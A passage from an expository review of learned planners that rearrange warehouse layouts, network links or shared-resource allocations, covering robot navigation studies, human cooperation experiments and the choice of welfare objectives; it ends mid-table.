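2. Between the two regions, a straight corridor for one robot is at most 2r wide and d long, so n corridors cover at most 2ndr. The free area is at least that large, so the planner can clear all the corridors and move the obstacles into the rest of the space.
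3. Every robot now has a path that avoids all obstacles and all the other robots' starting positions and destinations. An earlier theorem shows that, in this situation, a routing program can bring every robot to its destination.

The earlier theorem holds because no robot has to park in another's way. Even if their corridors cross, the robots could set off one at a time, each waiting at its start until the previous one has arrived. This might be slow, but the theorem guarantees only that every robot arrives.

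The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Overlapping corridors use less floor than the formula allows for, so a more crowded room may also work. The proof treats obstacles as if they could fill any leftover space, but real shelves have a fixed shape. The free floor between the corridors may be large enough in total but too narrow for a shelf to fit anywhere, in which case the theorem does not help.

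A second theorem covers obstacles that move while the robots are driving. The planner no longer needs a large free area, only some free space and enough speed. If v is the highest speed of any robot, the planner must be able to shift obstacles at a rate of

area moved per second ≥ 2 · n · r · v

A robot of width 2r that drives at speed v covers new floor at a rate of 2rv. To prove the theorem, Gao and Prorok divide the journey into short periods. In each period, the planner clears the strip each robot is about to enter and moves the obstacles elsewhere, for example to floor that a robot has just left. They then let the length of the periods shrink to zero. They assume that the robots could reach their destinations without collisions if there were no obstacles.

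For the same ten robots at 1 m/s, the planner would have to move 5 m² of obstacles per second. This would be hard with loaded shelves, but may be possible with light screens or doors.

The theorems show when a good arrangement exists. To find one, Gao and Prorok train a program by reinforcement learning. Its reward combines the robots' average performance with penalties for each obstacle, such as for collisions. On an eight-by-eight grid with four robots, the program moves one obstacle at a time to a neighbouring cell before the robots set off. They trained it with 10 obstacles and tested it with up to 18. It outperformed both the original layouts and a simple rule that randomly moves away any obstacle blocking a robot's shortest path.

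The penalty can also represent the effort of moving things. In a test with 14 obstacles that moved while the robots drove, Gao and Prorok added a penalty for obstacle speed. The obstacles then travelled half as far, and the robots did only slightly worse.

### Training the robots and the layout together

In the 2022 experiments, the robots followed a fixed method of avoiding collisions, and only the obstacles adapted. Gao, Yang and Prorok (2024), in *Co-Optimization of Environment and Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Navigation*, train both. One network controls the robots, each of which knows only its own state and what nearby robots tell it. Another network reads the robots' starting positions and destinations and produces a layout. Training alternates between two phases:

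1. The layout network stays fixed while the robots practise in the layouts it produces and improve their policy.
2. The robots' policy stays fixed while the layout network tries out layouts and shifts towards those in which the robots do better.

Both phases use the same reward, which favours fast movement towards the destination and penalises collisions. Gao and colleagues prove that, with small enough training steps and accurate enough estimates, the layout network stays close to a locally best solution as the robots' policy changes. This does not guarantee the best combination of layout and policy. A very different pair might earn a higher reward, but training would never reach it if every small step towards it lowered the reward.

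They tested the method on four robots in three simulated warehouses, with 4 long shelves, 8 shorter ones or 16 small ones. The long and shorter shelves could slide along tracks, and the small ones could move within a small square. In all three warehouses, the robots took more direct routes, drove faster and more smoothly, and had fewer near-collisions than in a hand-designed or a random layout. The improvement was largest with 16 shelves, where the robots had the hardest task. The comparison does not include a layout optimised for robots with a fixed policy, so it does not show how much of the gain came from training the layout and the policy together.

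The optimised layouts were often irregular even when the task was symmetrical. If two robots would reach the same gap at the same time, making one route slightly longer determines which goes first.

An added obstacle can help for the same reason. In another test, 8, 12 or 16 robots stood in a circle and each had to reach the opposite side. The planner chose the size of a round obstacle in the middle. An obstacle of the right size made all the robots go around it clockwise. Without an obstacle, their routes were about as efficient, but they had more near-collisions because their shortest paths all crossed at the centre. A much larger obstacle forced them into long detours. The best size increased with the number of robots.

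### Calculating which way to move a shelf

The 2024 method learns by trial which layouts work. *Differentiable Environment-Trajectory Co-Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Navigation* instead calculates how a small change to the layout would alter the robots' paths. It solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to find paths that bring the robots to their destinations with little effort and no collisions, and the outer problem is to find the layout in which those paths are safest.

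Suppose a robot passes a shelf as closely as it is allowed to. If the shelf moves 1 cm towards the path, that part of the path has to move 1 cm too. With many robots and shelves, the effects are harder to follow, but the same idea applies. Let θ be the positions of the shelves, z the robots' best paths together with some auxiliary variables, and C(θ, z) = 0 the equations that the best paths satisfy. When θ changes slightly, z must change so that the equations still hold, which gives

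dz/dθ = −(∂C/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂C/∂θ

The program uses this result to work out how moving each shelf would affect safety. It moves all the shelves a little in the direction that improves safety fastest, recomputes the paths and repeats.

This requires a safety measure that changes gradually. Whether a collision occurs is not enough, since two layouts may both be free of collisions although robots pass within a few centimetres of each other in one of them. The paper therefore gives a penalty whenever a robot comes within a distance τ of an obstacle or another robot. If the gap is g, the penalty is

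w / (g + ε)

where w and ε are constants. The penalty is zero for gaps larger than τ. The program averages the penalties over the journey and converts them to a score that is 1 if no robot ever comes too close.

The table gives results for two of the six scenarios. Path efficiency is the shortest possible distance divided by the distance driven, averaged over the robots, where a robot that fails to arrive scores 0. The last column shows how long the program took to find the robots' paths, as a multiple of the time for the optimised layout.

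| Scenario | Layout | Safety score | Path efficiency | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 8 robots | Optimised | 0.944 | 0.944 | 1.0 |
| | Regular | 0.909 | 0.916 | 2.3 |
| | Random | 0.913 | 0.909 | 2.4 |
| Crossing, 12 vehicles | Optimised roundabout | 0.652 | 0.891 | 1.0 |
| | No roundabout | 0.586 | 0.885 | 1.8 |
| | Large roundabout | 0.607 | 0.793 | 1.0 |

The program optimised the safety score, so higher scores were expected. The collision and path results are stronger evidence of improvement. With eight robots, the optimised warehouse had no collisions, compared with an average of 0.06 per robot in the regular layout and 0.14 in the random one. Paths were also slightly more efficient, although the layout search did not optimise for efficiency. The roundabout confirms the 2024 finding that an obstacle can make a crossing safer than open space.

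In the warehouse scenario, the program produced a new layout for each set of starting positions and destinations. Because an operator would rarely move shelves for every round of trips, the paper also optimises a single layout for many random tasks with four robots. This layout scored 0.929 for safety, compared with 0.896 for the regular one, so most of the benefit does not seem to depend on tailoring the layout to each task.

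The method works only for changes the planner can make gradually, such as moving a shelf or widening a roundabout, and not for deciding whether to build a wall. Like the 2024 method, it may also produce a layout that is only locally best.

### What self-interested agents would change

The robots in the 2024 study share the planner's goal, so what they learn usually helps the planner. In Perolat and colleagues' apple game, by contrast, players learned to guard narrow entrances and keep the apples for themselves. If the warehouse robots belonged to rival companies, a robot might likewise learn to block an aisle because the delay would hurt its competitors more than it hurt its own company.

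Traffic is also easier to forecast for robots than for human drivers. The operator can run the same routing program in a simulator and in the real warehouse, and the program's rules stay the same when a shelf moves. Stress-Relief Annealing can even predict traffic with the simple rule that every robot takes a shortest route. Town planners make similar assumptions about drivers, but drivers may also change their destinations, travel at another time or stay at home.

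The guarantees for robots in Gao and Prorok's theorems also depend on the assumption that every robot follows its assigned path exactly. In the proof of the first theorem, some robots may have to wait so that others can pass. A driver in a hurry might not wait, and could block the crossing for everybody even if the planner had cleared a corridor for each car.

The roundabout result has the same limitation. In the scenario, the agents are vehicles on public roads, but a single program computes all twelve paths together, so the result applies to a fleet under common control. It does not show that the same roundabout would be best for twelve drivers who each choose their own path and speed.

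Finally, a warehouse operator can ignore how the work is divided among the robots. In the optimised layouts, some robots slow down or take a detour to let others go first. The operator loses nothing if the same robot always waits. If people had to make the detours, the operator would also have to consider who makes them.

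## Planners tested on human groups: links and shared resources

Unlike warehouse robots, people can refuse to follow a planner's directions. Two experiments led by researchers at Google DeepMind tested trained planners on groups of paid volunteers. One planner recommended who should be linked to whom, and the other decided how much of a shared resource each person received.

### A game between neighbours

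McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, placed 16 people at a time on a network, where linked players were neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. Defecting cost nothing and gave nothing.

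A player with four cooperating neighbours could therefore earn 0.40 by defecting but only 0.20 by cooperating. If everyone defected, nobody earned anything, so the game was another social dilemma.

After each round, the planner saw the network and every player's latest choice. It could recommend creating any missing link or breaking any existing one. Sixteen players form 120 pairs, so there are 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible sets of recommendations, including the null intervention, which recommends nothing. The players then accepted or rejected the recommendations they received.

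The planner's reward combined the players' accumulated earnings with a measure of the quality of its recommendations. The study aimed for cooperation, which was not itself the reward but is closely related to it in this game. For each neighbour, a cooperator pays 0.05 and creates 0.10, so the group's total earnings in a round are 0.05 times the number of neighbours each cooperator has, summed over all cooperators. High earnings therefore require many cooperators with many neighbours each, and a link between two defectors adds nothing.

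### Practising on simulated people

Learning by trial and error on real groups would have taken far too long. McKee and colleagues first ran 35 groups, with 560 people in all, under three simple planners. They used the records to build bots that behave roughly like the participants. From the second round on, a bot cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁n + β₂m + β₃(m/n) + θ

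Here n is the bot's number of neighbours and m is how many of them cooperate. Each bot has a disposition, θ, which is a random number fixed for the whole game. The β values are the same for all bots. A bot accepts a recommendation with one of four probabilities, depending on whether the recommendation is to make or break the link and whether the other player's last choice was to cooperate.

The planner was a graph network, which passes messages along links much as OBOE's relational model does. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies from different random starting points, each for up to 50 million simulated rounds, whereas the 35 human groups had played 525 rounds in total. All the copies learned similar policies, and the researchers then used one of them to advise real people.

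### Cooperation with and without the planner

Across all the groups in the main comparison, 69.5% of players cooperated in the first round. The last round looked like this:

| Planner | People (groups) | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Static network, no recommendations | 176 (11) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 (13) | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 176 (11) | 61.2% |
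| Learned planner | 208 (13) | 77.7% |

Cooperation fell over time under the first three planners and rose under the learned one. The groups with the learned planner also earned more and had less inequality than the others.

The random planner recommended changing 30% of all pairs in each round. The clustering planner recommended breaking links between cooperators and defectors, then linking cooperators with one another. It also added a few random changes.

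McKee and colleagues group the random and clustering planners together as earlier strategies that separate defectors from cooperators. Together, the two were tested on 384 people in 24 groups. Only the clustering planner separates defectors by design. The random planner ignores what players chose, although players can use its recommendations to drop defectors. The comparison with clustering is therefore the better test of whether isolating defectors works less well than the learned planner's approach. The learned planner beat the clustering planner by 16.5 percentage points.

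Clustering, which isolates defectors, has done better elsewhere. McKee and colleagues took the idea from *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), which reports experiments with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners. Those bots were part of the network and had only local information, while McKee and colleagues used a central planner with full information. The 2023 result therefore shows only that the learned planner beat one version of clustering in one game.

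### Small, cooperative neighbourhoods for defectors

The learned planner's recommendations depended strongly on what the two players had just done:

| Last choices of the pair | If not linked, recommends a link | If linked, recommends breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

Early in the game, the planner recommended many links between defectors and cooperators, and later it recommended breaking more of them. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations to link with a cooperator in each of the first four rounds and 0.9 in each of the last four.

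The resulting network had a dense core and a sparse edge. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core, and defectors made up 61.2% of the edge. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, almost all of whom cooperated. This limited how many people a defector could exploit, while still exposing the defector to examples of cooperation.

Under the clustering planner, defectors' earnings fell until defecting had little advantage left. Defectors under the learned planner never earned less, on average, than cooperators, so people who switched to cooperating probably did so for reasons other than immediate gain. McKee and colleagues suggest a sense of fairness and a wish to conform, but did not test either.

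They did test whether this pattern of recommendations was enough to explain the planner's success. They wrote an "encouragement" rule that uses only the two players' last choices and the round number. Its chance of recommending that a mixed pair break their link rises from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. They also tried two planners that produced many links without encouraging defectors, in case the number of links was what mattered. In the table, a positive trend means that cooperation rose during the game:

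| Planner | People (groups) | Trend in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | 208 (13) | +0.04 |
| Encouragement rule | 224 (14) | +0.04 |
| About as many links, ignoring players' choices | 192 (12) | −0.17 |
| As many links as possible | 208 (13) | −0.51 |

The encouragement rule worked about as well as the neural network, so the neural network's success doesn't seem to depend on anything more complicated than that rule. Linking as many people as possible was worse than leaving the links alone (which had a trend of −0.24), probably because it gives each defector up to 15 people to take from.

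The follow-up studies do not establish which part of the pattern matters. The encouragement rule differs from clustering in at least two ways. It allows some mixed links, and it separates defectors from one another. One could test a rule that separates defectors from one another but cuts every mixed link from the start. If that rule did equally well, allowing mixed links would not be the reason for the encouragement rule's success.

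The planner's advantage may also depend on players having to treat all their neighbours alike. A cooperator who wants to stop helping one defector must then either break the link or defect against everyone. Kobe University (2025) describes an experiment on a similar dilemma with more than 2,000 students, in which some players could choose a separate action for each neighbour. This freedom raised cooperation without a planner. A planner that changes links might add less in such a game.

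### Dividing a field of flowers

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the planner changes what each person holds and leaves the links between people unchanged. Four players share a field that starts with 200 flowers. In each round, the planner gives each player some of the flowers. Each player keeps part of this share to earn money and returns the rest. The number of returned flowers grows by 40%, but the field can never hold more than 200.

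If the field has R flowers, the planner gives eᵢ to player i and the player returns cᵢ, then the next round starts with

min(200, R − Σᵢ eᵢ + 1.4 · Σᵢ cᵢ)

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, shows a round in which four players receive 50 flowers each. Two of them return 14 and 28 flowers, and the other two keep everything. The field then has 1.4 × 42 = 58.8 flowers.

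When the planner gives out the whole field, players can keep about 29% of it each round without shrinking it, because the remaining 71.4% grows by a factor of 1.4, back to 100%. Starting from a full field, the group can keep about 57 flowers a round, or 2,286 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, the group gets 200 flowers and the game ends.

The planner can give each of the four players any share of the flowers and leave the rest in the field. This division affects the players' income and also determines who can help to restore the field, because a player who receives no flowers has nothing to return. Players cannot refuse an allocation.

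Koster and colleagues compared the learned planner with three fixed rules, all of which divide the field equally in the first round. After that, player i receives

eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/Σⱼ cⱼ

where the c values are what players returned in the previous round. With w = 1, everyone receives the same. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned. The mixed rule sets w to 0.5.

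In the example with 58.8 flowers left, the equal rule gives each of the four players 14.7. The proportional rule gives 19.6 and 39.2 to the two players who returned something, and nothing to the other two. The players who get nothing can never recover under this rule, because they will have nothing to return in the next round either.

The planner's objective was the total number of flowers the players kept over 40 rounds, with no term for equality. Several of the same researchers had worked on an earlier planner that maximised players' votes instead.

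To train the planner, Koster and colleagues first recorded 537 human games under various rules, including random allocation. They then trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network receives the same information as a player (the size of the field, the four current offers and what everyone returned last time), retains information from earlier rounds, and predicts what share of their offer the player will return. The planner learned by playing with groups of four of these virtual players.

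### More flowers, shared more equally

In the first experiment with the finished planner, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, 40 under each rule. The results were as follows:

| Rule | Gini index | At least one player still active at the end | All four still active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
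| Learned planner | just over 0.2 | 65% | about 36% |

The proportional rule had the highest collective return of the three fixed rules. The learned planner's return was about 150% higher than the proportional rule's, and the planner also shared the gains more equally. The equal and mixed rules had even lower Gini indices, but mainly because the field usually collapsed and left everyone with little.

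The result is less impressive if the main objective is to keep all four players in the game. The learned planner did so in about 14 of 40 games, compared with 12 for the mixed rule. Its main advantage was that players earned more.

Under the proportional rule, games with a higher total were less equal, but under the learned planner, games that lasted to the end were more equal when their total was higher. This was a by-product of maximising the total in this game, and it might not appear with a different growth rate or group.

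### A rule that players can understand

Koster and colleagues found that when the field was nearly empty, the planner gave most of the flowers to players who had returned a lot. When the field was full, it shared them more equally. It often gave nothing to a player who had kept everything, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made that player a generous offer.

They turned this into a simple rule by letting w in the earlier formula depend on the size of the field:

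w = (R/200)²²

They chose the exponent of 22 because it gave the highest total with virtual players. It makes the rule almost entirely proportional unless the field is nearly full:

| Flowers in the field | w, the weight on equal shares |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1 |
| 190 | 0.32 |
| 180 | 0.10 |
| 150 | 0.002 |

Suppose the field is down to 58.8 flowers, as in the earlier example, and the two players who returned something now return 90% of what they get. The field grows by 26% a round, to 74, 93, 118, 148 and 187 flowers. The other two players receive practically nothing for those five rounds. The rule then offers each of them about 10 flowers, so they can take part again. If it had brought them back much earlier, their shares would have been too small to make much difference.

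In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, the simple rule and the learned planner both achieved a higher total than the proportional rule, and their two totals did not differ significantly. The simple rule had the lowest Gini index of the three. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on 990 human games and compared it with the simple rule in 160 new groups. The new planner produced a somewhat higher total, but the simple rule again produced more equality.

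Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and they were more willing to play under it again. Each person rated only the rule they had just played under, so nobody chose between the two.

The two groups also received different information. Players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the learned planner read only that it aimed to help all players make as much money as possible. The ratings may therefore reflect the explanation as much as the rule, and the experiment does not show that players would have disliked the learned planner's allocations if someone had explained them equally well. The preference still matters because a rule that its designers can explain has a practical advantage over one that they can't.

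A rule that players understand may be easier to exploit. When the field is full, everyone gets 50 flowers no matter what they returned. If three players return at least 95% of their flowers, the fourth can keep all 50 in every round, and the field stays full. If the three return only the sustainable 71%, the field falls to 150 and the fourth player gets almost nothing in the next round. The rule therefore protects moderate contributors from free riding fairly well, but not very generous ones. Koster and colleagues told the players how the rule worked, and it still did well over 40 rounds.

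### Many shared fields on one network

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, June 2026) combines links with allocation in a simulation of 50 people. Each person has a pool that they share with their neighbours, so people with many links take part in many pools. People cooperate by contributing to these pools, which they cannot do if they have too little. The pools grow, and the planner decides how to divide each one among its members.

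Equal division drove cooperation to almost zero. Proportional division kept it at about 50%, with a Gini index of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected people, a learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini index of about 0.3. The planner's reward was the average amount people held, with no term for equality.

Oin and colleagues also extracted a simpler rule, which divides each pool differently depending on how many links the person at its centre has. If that person has few links, the rule sometimes lets them keep more of their own pool. If they have a moderate number, it divides the pool mostly by contribution. If they have many and the people around them are well off, it divides the pool more equally. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, this rule kept cooperation high on all four network types tested. The neural planner eventually did worse on two of them.

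Sharing every pool equally does not make everyone equally rich, because well-connected people draw from more pools. On the networks with a few highly connected people, full cooperation and equal division of each pool would still give a Gini index of about 0.28. The simpler rule gave almost exactly the same figure. To reduce inequality further, a planner would have to favour people with few links or change the links.

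The study relied heavily on a simple rule from Koster and colleagues' earlier work with people. Training succeeded in seven of eight runs when the planner began by imitating a set of rules that included this one, and failed in all eight when the set left it out.

The study used only simulated people, so it does not test how real people would react to these allocations. The simulated people mostly copy neighbours who earn more, and they cannot form or break links. The copying rule is a particular concern because cooperation increased in McKee and colleagues' groups even though defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average. People who copied higher earners would probably have behaved differently. An allocation rule that works on such imitators may be too strict, or not strict enough, for real people.

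### What carried over from simulated to real players

In both experiments, a planner trained only on simulated players also worked with real people. Simulations with Koster and colleagues' virtual players predicted the human results in some detail. For each rule in the first experiment, the totals, the inequality and the time at which the field ran out had similar distributions in simulated and human games. The simulations also correctly predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the learned planner, although the virtual players' training data contained no games under the simple rule.

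The training data probably helped. OBOE learned from games in which no planner had intervened, whereas both of these teams first tried a range of interventions on people, some of them random, so their simulated players could learn how people respond to unusual offers or changes in their links. This makes the predictions more reliable but requires experiments on people before the planner is ready, which are easy to run in a 20-minute game and much harder in a town.

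The games were also simple. In each round, a player either chose whether to cooperate or defect, or picked a number, and responded to at most a few recommendations. A model of player behavior with a few fitted values was enough for McKee and colleagues, but it might not be enough for people who can talk, make promises or hold long-standing grudges.

Some researchers now use language models as simulated players, which could make it easier to study new games. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), groups of four decided how much to pay into a shared pot after seeing what a leader had paid. The experimenters either let the leader choose the amount or imposed it. Both language models and 120 human participants paid more when the leader had paid more, and also when the leader had been forced to pay. But the sizes of the effects differed:

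| Effect on what the others paid | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's contribution | 0.794 | 0.491 |
| Forcing the leader to contribute | 0.104 | 0.251 |

A planner that relied on the language models would overestimate the first effect and underestimate the second by more than half. It could then choose the less helpful change, even though it correctly predicted that both would help.

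*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (November 2026) tries to base such players on human data. It builds 3,691 profiles from the records of 366 games, each with a different design, and uses them to simulate designs that are not in the records.

### Small stakes and short games

McKee and colleagues' participants spent an average of 26.5 minutes on the study and earned $11.79. Koster and colleagues' participants spent 15 to 35 minutes and earned about £15 an hour. At the exchange rate they were shown, a player who went five rounds without a fair, sustainable share lost about 57 pence. Someone who loses a start-up loan or a group of colleagues has far more reason to resist, complain or look for a way around the planner than these players did.

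Stakes could also help the planner, since people might take more care of a field they depend on. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. Koster and colleagues recruited only people in the UK and the US, and caution that their results may not apply elsewhere or in more complex situations.

The length of the game matters because people learn. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* notes that people tend to play repeated resource games less sustainably over time. To test whether this would happen under their planner, Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three games in a row, each averaging about 27 rounds. The total rose from the first game to the third with the retrained planner but fell with the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had read an explanation of how much everyone could keep without shrinking the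 field.

This is good evidence that the planner's benefit did not come only from people being new to the game. It covers about 80 rounds in one sitting. In simulation, games lasted 271 rounds on average under the original planner and 105 under the proportional rule, but Koster and colleagues stopped the human games in their first three experiments after 40 rounds.

McKee and colleagues had each person play only one game of 15 rounds. With more experience, players might notice that defecting often left them with a few cooperative neighbours and higher earnings. If enough people then defected on purpose, the planner would run out of cooperators to link to the defectors.

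Results can also depend on seemingly unimportant details of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) tested 7,100 people in games that differed in length, group size, payoffs and other features, because earlier studies of such games had often produced conflicting results. McKee and colleagues tested only one starting group size and one ratio of costs to benefits. If cooperating cost 0.09 per neighbour instead of 0.05, cooperators might be much less willing to accept a defector as a neighbour.

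### Consent to being moved or cut off

All participants in both experiments agreed to take part, and an ethics committee at Google DeepMind approved the studies. Agreeing to join an experiment does not mean agreeing to everything the planner does in it. Players in McKee and colleagues' experiment could reject individual recommendations, but players in Koster and colleagues' experiment could not reject an allocation. A player who had kept too much could therefore go several rounds without flowers.

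Even a right to refuse is hard to define, because a link involves two people and they can't both have full control over whether it continues. If either can end it, the planner can cut someone off by persuading all of that person's neighbours. If both must agree to end it, a defector can hold on to a cooperator who wants to leave.

A recommendation may also go against the interests of the person who receives it. When the planner asks a cooperator to link with a defector, the group may gain, but the cooperator pays 0.05 a round for the link and gets nothing back unless the defector starts cooperating. Someone who takes the recommendation for personal advice has not really agreed to this. To make an informed choice, players would need to know that the planner is trying to raise the whole group's earnings and may ask some of them to make a sacrifice.

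McKee and colleagues suggest that a language model could explain the planner's policy to the group. This would help only if the explanation were accurate, which is easier to check when the policy is a short written rule than when it is a neural network. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep mechanism design* that opaque algorithms that shape human interactions can have unwanted side effects, such as polarised opinions on social media. A planner that rewards only cooperation and earnings would not detect such effects.

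McKee and colleagues also propose letting people opt out of dealing with the planner, and say that affected communities should be able to steer or resist such systems. Opting out is simple in an online game, where a person loses a few dollars at most, but the option is much less useful to a farmer whose only water comes from a canal that the planner controls.

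## Choosing what the planner maximises

Some objectives fail because they measure the wrong thing, as when an objective based on travel distance brought a simulated warehouse to a halt. But even if the planner forecasts every agent's return correctly, and each return captures exactly what matters to that agent, the planner still has to combine the returns into one number.

### Five objectives for one orchard

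In the three-agent orchard example, the total favours opening a wall, and the Gini index favours doing nothing. Three other objectives are common:

- *Lowest return*, min(R₁, …, Rₖ). The planner makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. This rule, called *maximin*, is associated with the philosopher John Rawls.
- *Nash welfare*, R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₖ. The mathematician John Nash arrived at this product in his work on bargaining.
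- *Equality times productivity*, which multiplies the total by a measure of equality based on the Gini index.

| Objective | Do nothing (6, 6, 6) | Open a wall (12, 8, 1) | Move apples (7, 7, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 18 | 21 | 19 | Open a wall |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.35 | 0.07 | Do nothing |
| Lowest return | 6 | 1 | 5 | Do nothing |
| Nash welfare | 216 | 96 | 245 | Move apples |
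| Equality times productivity | 18 | 10 | 17 | Do nothing |

Maximising the total return, the lowest return and the product of the returns each leads to a different intervention. The change in the product depends on the proportional change in each return. Moving the apples multiplies two returns by 7/6 and the third by 5/6, which raises the product by 13%. Opening the wall multiplies the first return by 2, the second by 4/3 and the third by 1/6, so the product falls by more than half.

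Maximin depends only on the worst-off agent's return, so it ranks (6, 6, 6) above (5, 100, 100). The product of returns works poorly when returns are zero or negative. If one agent's return is zero, the product is zero however well the others do. Fines in Cleanup and Harvest can make returns negative, and two negative returns multiply to a positive number.

A planner can also mix objectives. In their 2024 apple game, Zhang and colleagues use

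η · (total) + (1 − η) · (lowest return), with η between 0 and 1

In the three-agent example, a planner maximising this mix does nothing when η is below 0.5, moves the apples when it is between 0.5 and 0.67, and opens the wall when it is higher. At the same η, the total has more influence in a larger group, because it grows with the number of agents and the lowest return does not.

The Gini index is the only objective in the table that can rank an outcome above one that is better for everybody. A planner that minimises only the index would choose a blight that leaves each agent one apple over moving the apples. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case with costs, where lower is better. Costs of (3, 3) score better on the index than costs of (1, 2), although both agents are worse off. Several other inequality measures have the same flaw, which makes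 them dangerous as a planner's only goal, though they are useful for describing a group.

### Equality times productivity

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to tax simulated workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. One version of the planner maximised

(1 − k/(k − 1) · G) × (total coins)

The factor k/(k − 1) makes the equality term exactly 0 when one of the k agents has everything.

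This product works like a weighted sum. Multiplying it out gives the total return minus 1/(k − 1) times the sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents. With four agents, each coin counts 0 if it belongs to the richest, 2/3 if it belongs to the second richest, 4/3 for the third and 2 for the poorest. With only two agents, the objective is twice the lower return, so the planner follows maximin.

This is why it rejects moving the apples in the three-agent example. The apple that the third agent would lose counts 2, while the two apples that the others would gain count 0 and 1.

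The objective also leaves out effort. It counts only the workers' coins, but their utility rises with coins and falls with labour. A tax that made everyone work much harder for slightly more money would raise the planner's score. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried a second objective, a weighted sum of the workers' utilities in which poorer workers count for more.

With four workers on an open map, the planner improved equality times productivity by more than 12% and the weighted utilities by more than 8% compared with a standard formula for optimal taxes by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

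The choice of objective also changed which of the existing tax systems scored higher. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal income tax on the weighted utilities, but the federal tax often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Having no tax always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality, so a planner that maximised total productivity would have chosen no tax.

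An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than without taxes. Multiplying equality by productivity gives a gain of roughly 31%, but someone who cared mostly about output would consider the result a loss. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the planner's marginal tax rates were above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% on lower incomes, which voters would be unlikely to accept. The planner redistributed the revenue equally, so such rates could still raise its score.

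### Which comparisons make sense

A planner that adds up the agents' returns treats an apple as worth the same whoever gets it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that even an unweighted average is a judgement about how to distribute benefits, so the planner cannot avoid making one.

Hall and colleagues try to derive the formula from assumptions that the planner can state and defend. They develop an argument that Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) made in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, using results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. They start with three axioms:

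1. If every agent is better off under x than under y, the planner prefers x.
2. The ranking of x and y depends only on how the agents fare under x and y, and not on other options.
3. Very small changes in how the agents fare cannot suddenly reverse a clear preference.

When there are at least three possible outcomes, these axioms imply that the planner's ranking comes from a continuous function of the individual results. The form of the function then depends on which comparisons between agents are meaningful:

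| What the planner can compare | A meaningful statement | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | "Ann is worse off than Ben" | Lowest return |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | "Ann gains twice as much as Ben loses" | Sum, possibly weighted |
| Levels as well as gains and losses | Both of the above | Average, adjusted for inequality |
| Only each agent's own gains | "Ann gains twice as much from x as from y" | Product of gains over a benchmark |

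Some rows need extra assumptions. If the planner knows only who is worse off, the axioms and equal treatment of all agents would also let it maximise the return of the median agent or the best-off agent. Hall and colleagues arrive at maximin by adding the assumption that taking from a better-off agent to help a worse-off one never makes things worse, provided the two do not swap places.

In the third row, the planner can choose how strongly to penalise inequality. One permitted form, restated for returns, is the average × (1 − γG), with γ between 0 and 1. In the orchard, the wall scores highest when γ is below 1/3, moving the apples scores highest when γ is between 1/3 and 3/4, and doing nothing scores highest when γ is above 3/4. So even a planner that knows everything about how the agents compare must still decide how much equality is worth.

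Hall and colleagues simulate a server that divides its transmitting power among three people watching videos over a changing wireless connection. Maximising the sum of their frame rates gives all the power to the viewer who can use it most efficiently. Maximin equalises the frame rates as far as possible, however much power that wastes on a bad connection. Maximising the product of the frame rates gives each viewer the same power until someone's video reaches its full frame rate.

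The main practical benefit of this approach is that the planner has to give its reasons. Hall and colleagues ask designers to publish the comparison they assumed along with the objective. For example, the operator of an overloaded power grid could say that it chose to minimise the total solar power it turns away because all the households have identical panels and pay the same tariff. A household with different panels could then dispute the claim that the panels are identical.

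### Changing one agent's units

Suppose the third agent in the orchard is a robot whose programmer gave it 3 points per apple instead of 1. It behaves exactly as before, since tripling every reward does not change which action is best. But a planner that uses the robots' own reward scores now sees different numbers:

| Objective | Do nothing (6, 6, 18) | Open a wall (12, 8, 3) | Move apples (7, 7, 15) | Choice | Earlier choice |
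|---|---|---|---|---|---|
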